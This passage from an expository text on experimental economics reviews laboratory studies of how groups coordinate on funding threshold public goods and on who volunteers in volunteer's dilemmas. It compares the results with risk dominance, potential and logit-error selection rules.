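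An alternative is to pay some players enough that they take part whatever the others do, after which the rest follow. Bernstein and Winter derived the cheapest scheme of this kind. In the two-player project it costs 3, player 1's full cost, against 0.2 for the targeted subsidy. The larger payment guarantees provision, while the smaller one works only if players behave as risk dominance predicts. Under logit errors the smaller subsidy would fail, because player 1 would still gain only 1.2 from the completed project and lose 2.8 by starting alone, which would make the project easier to end than to begin. Provision is favoured in the long run only if the subsidy exceeds 1.

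The advice to pay those with the least to gain is also in tension with the advice to keep bad apples out. In the logit example, the bad apple values the project at 3.5 and pays 2. A subsidy of 0.5 makes joining easier for that player and quitting harder by the same amount, so the difficulty of collapse stays at 2.5. Only a subsidy above 1.75, almost the whole cost, rescues the project, whereas barring the player from contributing costs nothing. A reluctant player has to be won over if the project needs both of its players, but is better left out if enough others are willing to contribute.

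## Which equilibrium groups reach in experiments

Whether to subsidise a reluctant player or keep that player out depends on how people choose and what they expect of one another. Experimenters can study this by telling participants what a project costs and what it is worth to each of them, then letting them choose. They usually pay participants in cash according to the outcome. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they know which outcomes are equilibria and how much welfare was attainable.

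### Threshold projects with a refund

In 1991, Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee published a test of the theorem that players settle on an efficient split of the cost if they get their money back when the project fails. All seven of their groups of five provided the good, according to Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) in *Voluntary provision of public goods*. Groups whose members had unequal incomes or valued the good differently took longer to settle. The groups also seemed to repeat the same split from round to round. But identical players' contributions added up to exactly the cost in only 54% of rounds, Li (2015) reports in *Private Provision of Public Goods*.

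The 1992 experiment repeated the test with up to four units of the good, using the collection in rounds that Bagnoli and Lipman had proposed. Each group of five had 275 tokens in total, and each unit cost 50. The first unit was worth 100 to the group, the second 90, the third 80 and the fourth 50. Three units therefore gave the maximum welfare of $50+40+30=120$, and a fourth added nothing. The players knew all these figures, and the experimenters kept any payment above the cost. In some sessions they reshuffled the groups before every round, which produced 79 groups. Six other groups stayed together for 15 rounds.

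The reshuffled groups bought at least three units in 38 of the 79 cases. Based on the round-by-round totals, they achieved about 64% of the optimal welfare, defined as the value of the units minus everything the players paid. They lost 27% of the optimum by failing to buy units and another 9% by paying more than the price of a unit. The fixed groups also averaged 64%, and reached 80% in their last round. In the weakest fixed group, which achieved 41%, one member began offering almost their full value for the first unit and nothing for the second. The group bought a second unit only once after that.

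Ten of the reshuffled groups bought nothing, but none of them was in an equilibrium. Each offered between 44 and 49 of the 50 tokens needed for the first unit. The players' values for that unit added up to 100, which exceeded their offers by at least 51, or more than 10 per player on average. At least one player in each group would therefore have gained by adding the missing 1 to 6 tokens. The players were willing to pay for the unit but misjudged how much the others would offer.

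Successful groups were seldom in an equilibrium either, because they usually paid too much. Totals were exactly 50 in only 5 of 237 possible cases. Players did pass the first of Bagnoli and Lipman's tests, since nobody offered more for a unit than it was worth to them. But Bagnoli and colleagues conclude that the stricter tests needed for several units don't describe how people behave.

### Returning the surplus

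A player who fears paying too much may offer too little. Li therefore compared four rules for dealing with offers whose total exceeds the cost. For example, if a project costs 30 and five players offer 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4, the total exceeds the cost by 4.

| Rule | What the players pay |
|---|---|
| No rebate | 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 |
| Proportional rebate | 8.82, 7.06, 6.18, 4.41, 3.53 |
| Price cap | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4 |
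| Uniform price | Nothing, because the project fails |

Under the price cap, nobody pays more than the lowest cap that still covers the cost. The player who offered 10 would still pay 7 after offering 12, so a generous offer carries little risk. Under the uniform price rule, everyone who pays must pay the same amount, and anybody who offered less pays nothing. Covering the cost would take five players paying 6 each, four paying 7.5, three paying 10 or two paying 15. Too few players offered enough for any of these splits, so the project fails although the offers add up to more than its cost.

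All 60 of Li's participants played 25 rounds without a rebate, and 40 of them played 25 rounds under each of three other rules, which were a proportional rebate, a uniform price and a price cap. In one set of games, reshuffled groups of five valued the project at 10 each, and optimal welfare was 20. In another, groups of ten had values from 4 to 12, which the experimenters reassigned each round, and optimal welfare was 38. The price cap brought in more money than a proportional rebate or no rebate, and the project succeeded more often than without a rebate. The uniform price attracted much higher offers, with much of the increase coming from players who valued the project highly, but projects succeeded less often.

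The price cap, the proportional rebate and the game without a rebate all have the same undominated perfect equilibria. Eliminating implausible equilibria therefore can't by itself explain why people give more under the cap. A better explanation is that players are unsure what others will offer and consider the cost of offering too much.

Earlier results on rebates are mixed. Melanie Marks and Rachel Croson found that a proportional rebate did not significantly change contributions, but that contributions were higher when the surplus bought more of the good. Their groups contributed exactly the cost in 34% of rounds without a rebate and 7% of rounds with a proportional one. Sean Gailmard and Thomas Palfrey found that a proportional rebate raised contributions when players didn't know one another's values.

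### Competing projects without a refund

Donors often have several similar projects to choose from. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2013), in *Too many charities?*, gave each member of a group of four 55 tokens in each of 12 rounds. Players earned 2 points for each token they kept. If a project received at least 132 tokens, every member earned 1 point for each token in it, plus a bonus. If it fell short, members received nothing from it and lost the tokens they had contributed. The groups stayed the same throughout, and each of the four versions of the experiment had 12 groups.

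One version had a single project with a bonus of 30. The others added three projects with bonuses of 20, 30 or 40. Since a group had only 220 tokens, it could fund at most one project. A token in a funded project brought the group 4 points, so a group earned the most by putting all 220 into the project with the highest bonus. Each player then earned 250 points, or 260 if the bonus was 40. If the group contributed nothing, each player earned 110.

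| Projects available | Rounds in which a project was funded | Average earnings | Share of the optimum | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 116 of 144 | 189 | 76% | 57% |
| One, plus three worse | 116 of 144 | 188 | 75% | 55% |
| Four equally good | 69 of 144 | 143 | 57% | 24% |
| One, plus three better | 54 of 144 | 130 | 50% | 14% |

By the last measure, which excludes the value of the tokens, the groups with three better projects did about a quarter as well as the groups with only one.

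Adding three better projects made the players worse off because they couldn't agree which to fund. In the two versions of the game with several equally good or better alternatives, no group funded anything in the first round, whereas 18 of the other 24 groups did. Funding a project took at least three players, since two could supply only 110 tokens. If each player had picked one of four projects at random, at least three would have picked the same one 20% of the time. About half of the players in these two versions split their first contributions among several projects, which made success even less likely.

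The players could have avoided the problem by choosing the one project that stood out. They did so when it had the highest bonus, but when it had the lowest, they put money solely into that project in only 8% of choices and solely into the better ones in 56%. Payoff dominance thus describes the outcome the players aimed for, but not how they could reach it.

The single-project version also tests the potential rule. At the threshold, the project gives each player $132+30=162$ points, while the 132 tokens would be worth 264 points if the players kept them. The potential is therefore $162-264=-102$ for a funded project and 0 if nobody contributes, so the rule selects failure. Corazzini and colleagues judge that risk dominance selects failure too. Yet the groups funded the project 81% of the time and gave about 150 tokens on average, more than the total in any single-round equilibrium.

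This evidence against the potential rule would be stronger if the players had met only once. Members of a fixed group can reward past contributions, and Corazzini and colleagues found that players gave about 7 tokens more after a successful round than after a failed one. Groups may also do worse when the reward for success is smaller. In an earlier experiment without refunds, by Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker, groups succeeded only 31% of the time when the threshold was 44% of their resources, 27% when it was 87%, and 15% when it was 100%.

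### Who volunteers when costs differ

In a volunteer's dilemma, the pure equilibria differ in who volunteers, so experiments can show whether groups settle on the volunteer with the lowest cost. Andreas Diekmann's 1993 experiment assigned each participant a low or high cost of volunteering and asked for a single decision. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues reanalyse his data in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* and point out that he never matched the participants with one another. Calculating welfare from his data therefore requires assuming that the roles were matched at random.

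A later experiment had 144 students at Loyola Marymount University play 24 rounds, with new partners each round. The good was worth \$1 to each player, and volunteering cost \$0.20 or \$0.60. In the version covered here, everybody knew the costs in their group. Costs in the table are percentages of the good's value. The welfare figures are calculated from average volunteering rates, assuming players chose independently.

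| Group | Costs | Low-cost players who volunteered | High-cost players who volunteered | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diekmann, pairs | 40 and 50 | 67% | 45% | 71% |
| Diekmann, pairs | 10 and 50 | 95% | 19% | 91% |
| Diekmann, pairs | 20 and 80 | 84% | 7% | 82% |
| Diekmann, one low-cost and four high-cost players | 40 and 50 | 30% | 56% | 79% |
| Loyola Marymount, pairs | 20 and 60 | 92% | 16% | 88% |
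| Loyola Marymount, three players of each type | 20 and 60 | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The widest contrast in the Loyola Marymount data is between 91.9% for low-cost players in pairs and 6.5% for high-cost players in groups of six. When group size is the same, the figures for low-cost and high-cost players are 92% and 16% in pairs, and 53% and 7% in groups of six.

The low-cost player volunteered more often in every pair, contrary to the mixed equilibrium. With costs of 10 and 50, for example, the low-cost player volunteers 50% of the time in that equilibrium and the high-cost player 90%, but the observed rates were 95% and 19%. But in Diekmann's five-player game, the high-cost players volunteered more often, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. Both types volunteered far more than the predicted 1% for low-cost players and 21% for high-cost players. A group would have had about 2.5 volunteers on average,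 so the good was almost always provided and the main loss was duplicated effort.

A difference in costs can help a pair decide who should act. When both members of a Loyola Marymount pair had a cost of 20, each volunteered only 51% of the time, and the pair achieved about 73% of the optimum. Pairs in which both members had a cost of 60 achieved about 54%, while pairs with one member at each cost achieved 88%. Theories of selection that treat players symmetrically can explain why equal pairs have difficulty, since nothing distinguishes one member from the other.

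These two experiments can't show which selection rule people follow. All players valued the good equally, so risk dominance, the highest potential and rare logit errors all select a low-cost volunteer. The rules make different predictions only when values differ too, as they did in Kawagoe and colleagues' own experiment at Chuo University in Japan in 2016. Volunteering cost 200 yen for one type of player and 400 for the other, and each participant played a two-player and a three-player game once. Fifteen pairs played each of three versions.

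| Values to the low-cost and high-cost player | Only the low-cost player volunteered | Only the high-cost player volunteered | Both volunteered | Nobody volunteered | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 1,000 | 60% | 13% | 27% | 0% | 90% |
| 600 and 600 | 73% | 0% | 13% | 13% | 81% |
| 350 and 600 | 13% | 27% | 20% | 40% | 42% |

The published outcomes and volunteering rates for the first version differ by one player, so the welfare share for that version is approximate. The low-cost player has the lower ratio of cost to value in all three versions, so the equilibrium in which that player volunteers is risk-dominant. Risk dominance therefore predicts the usual outcome in the first two versions but not in the third.

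Rare logit errors give a different prediction for the third version. If the low-cost player volunteers, they lose only 150 by stopping, since the good is worth 350 and costs 200. If the high-cost player volunteers instead, the high-cost player loses 200 by stopping and the low-cost player loses 200 by volunteering needlessly, so errors are less likely to end this arrangement. In the experiment, the high-cost player was the only volunteer in four pairs and the low-cost player in two. This is weak evidence for the theoretical claim that a higher-cost but more reliable player may provide the good, because six pairs is a tiny sample, the players had no chance to make and correct mistakes, and the most common outcome was that nobody volunteered.

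A simpler model accounts for that failure. It assumes that each player thinks the other is equally likely to volunteer or not, and so volunteers only if the cost is less than half the value. In the third version, the model predicts that neither player volunteers, because the costs are 200 and 400 and half the values are 175 and 300. In the second, it predicts that only the low-cost player volunteers, which happened 73% of the time. But it also predicts that both players volunteer in the first version, which happened in only 27% of pairs, and it never predicts that the high-cost player volunteers alone.

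The three-player results are harder to reconcile with any single rule. With one low-cost and two high-cost players, risk dominance and rare logit errors both select the equilibrium in which only the low-cost player volunteers, in every version of the game. When everybody valued the good at 1,000, the low-cost player volunteered alone in five of 12 groups, and no high-cost player did. When the high-cost players valued it at 1,800 and the low-cost player at 1,000, a high-cost player volunteered alone in five groups and the low-cost player in one. When those values were 1,000 and 600, a high-cost player volunteered alone in three groups and the low-cost player in one.

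Among groups with two low-cost players and one high-cost player, 15 across the three versions had exactly one volunteer. The volunteer was a low-cost player in nine of these groups, compared with about ten expected if one of the three players had been chosen at random.

The size of the difference between players seems to matter as well as its direction. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the player with the lower ratio of cost to value acts, however small the gap. In Kawagoe and colleagues' games with equal values, the high-cost player's ratio was twice the low-cost player's, and when only one player acted, it was usually a low-cost player. In their other games, the ratios were much closer, such as 0.20 and 0.22, and the outcomes were less predictable. Diekmann's pairs fit this pattern, since the players' rates of acting were closest when the costs were 40 and 50.

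Kawagoe and colleagues reach a related conclusion by comparing several models. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make logit errors but correctly anticipate how often the others will volunteer, best fit both Diekmann's data and their own. It scored 407 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, compared with 414 for the coin-toss model and 475 for the mixed equilibrium. A model in which players dislike unequal payoffs scored 410, but its estimates showed no significant aversion to inequality. The best model still describes rather noisy choices, so it predicts how often each outcome occurs without selecting a single equilibrium.

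### Larger groups

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the symmetric mixed equilibrium with groups of 2 to 12. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the prediction.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with quantal response equilibrium. In a group of $n$ identical players with value $v$ and cost $c$, each volunteers with the probability $p$ that solves

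$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda[c-v(1-p)^{n-1}]}}.$$

A player volunteers with probability at least $1/(1+e^{\lambda c})$, even when somebody else will almost certainly act. This minimum doesn't depend on group size, so the chance that nobody volunteers eventually falls towards zero as players are added.

With a value of 10, a cost of 4 and a precision $\lambda$ of 0.5, each member of a pair volunteers 56% of the time, and the pair fails about 20% of the time. In a group of twelve, each player volunteers 19% of the time, but the group fails 8.5% of the time. In the mixed equilibrium without errors, a pair fails 16% of the time and a group of twelve fails 37% of the time.

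The Loyola Marymount experiment gave a similar result. With known costs, pairs failed 18.5% of the time and groups of six 14%, whereas the experimenters' benchmark equilibrium predicted 10% and 21%. The larger groups succeeded more often because they had more people who might act, even though a bigger share of their members volunteered rarely or never.

### Minimum-effort games

All players in a minimum-effort game prefer the highest common effort, but anyone who tries harder than the others wastes the extra effort. According to Corazzini and colleagues, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed in 1990 that people can quickly converge on a safer equilibrium that is worse for everyone. This supports risk dominance over payoff dominance. The potential rule also predicts this outcome when the players' combined marginal cost exceeds one player's marginal benefit.

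In other coordination experiments, groups have reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium. A 2007 survey by Giovanna Devetag and Andreas Ortmann found that efficient coordination is more likely when people play many rounds with the same partners, receive feedback between rounds and can adjust their choices in small steps. None of these conditions changes which equilibrium has the highest potential in a single round, so the potential rule doesn't account for them. An organizer could use them to improve the outcome, for example by letting contributors increase their commitments gradually.

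In Corazzini and colleagues' single-project game, failure also had the higher potential, but most groups succeeded from the first round. Their groups had only four members, and success brought each player a large bonus. Three players could supply all 132 tokens, so a group could succeed without one of its members. In a minimum-effort game, by contrast, one cautious player is enough to hold the whole group back.

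### How far the results reach

The experiments are short compared with the processes behind long-run selection. Diekmann's participants and Kawagoe and colleagues' players had no chance to learn from a game's outcome. Corazzini and colleagues' groups played 12 rounds, the fixed groups of Bagnoli and colleagues 15, and Li's participants 25 under each rule they played. But in the earlier example of a strong and a weak player, a pair with the wrong volunteer needed about 1,600 revisions on average to change roles. Experiments this short can show where people start and how they first adjust, but they can't refute a prediction about where play would spend most of its time after thousands of rounds.

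Learning within the experiments was also uneven. In the game with four equally good projects, the number of groups that funded one rose from none in round 1 to eight in round 6, then fell to five in round 12. Some decline is likely when players know that the game is about to end, because they can no longer gain from future cooperation. The decline may also be the start of a slower collapse. In the 1992 experiment, the fixed groups' welfare fell from 66% of the optimum to 62% in the middle five rounds, then recovered to 66%.

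Keeping the same partners also changes the game. Members of a fixed group can respond to what the others did earlier, so contributions that would be irrational in a single round may be part of an equilibrium of the whole series. Reshuffling the groups removes most of this effect but also prevents any group from settling on a division of the work. Experimenters therefore have to choose between testing the one-shot theory more closely and better representing neighbours or colleagues who meet repeatedly.

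In most of the experiments, players knew everyone's payoffs, which real contributors seldom do. The Loyola Marymount experiment included sessions in which players knew only their own cost and the odds of the others' costs. The average volunteering rate rose from 37.5% to 46.5%, but the failure rate also rose, from 18.5% to 21% in pairs and from 14% to about 19% in groups of six. Players could no longer tell when they had the lowest cost, so some groups had too many volunteers and others had none. Average earnings were lower than with full information. Li's price cap still performed better than a proportional rebate or no rebate when players didn't know one another's values.

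Participants played for small sums. Bagnoli and colleagues' participants earned between \$12 and \$20 for an hour, and Kawagoe and colleagues' about 1,276 yen, roughly \$10. In the Loyola Marymount experiment, the difference between a low and a high cost was 40 cents. It is unclear whether people would be as willing to risk a needless contribution if it cost them a month's income. Higher stakes might reduce the errors that help large groups succeed by making people more careful, but would also make failure more costly.

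The payoffs that experimenters set may also differ from what participants care about. Only one of the 144 Loyola Marymount students volunteered in every round, and three never did. Some people may enjoy helping, which lowers their real cost of volunteering below the stated one, while others may resent helping when nobody else does, which raises it. The equilibrium that the experimenter calls efficient may therefore not be the best one for the participants. Experience also affected choices, since a student who had just received the good without volunteering was about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the next round, even with the same costs.
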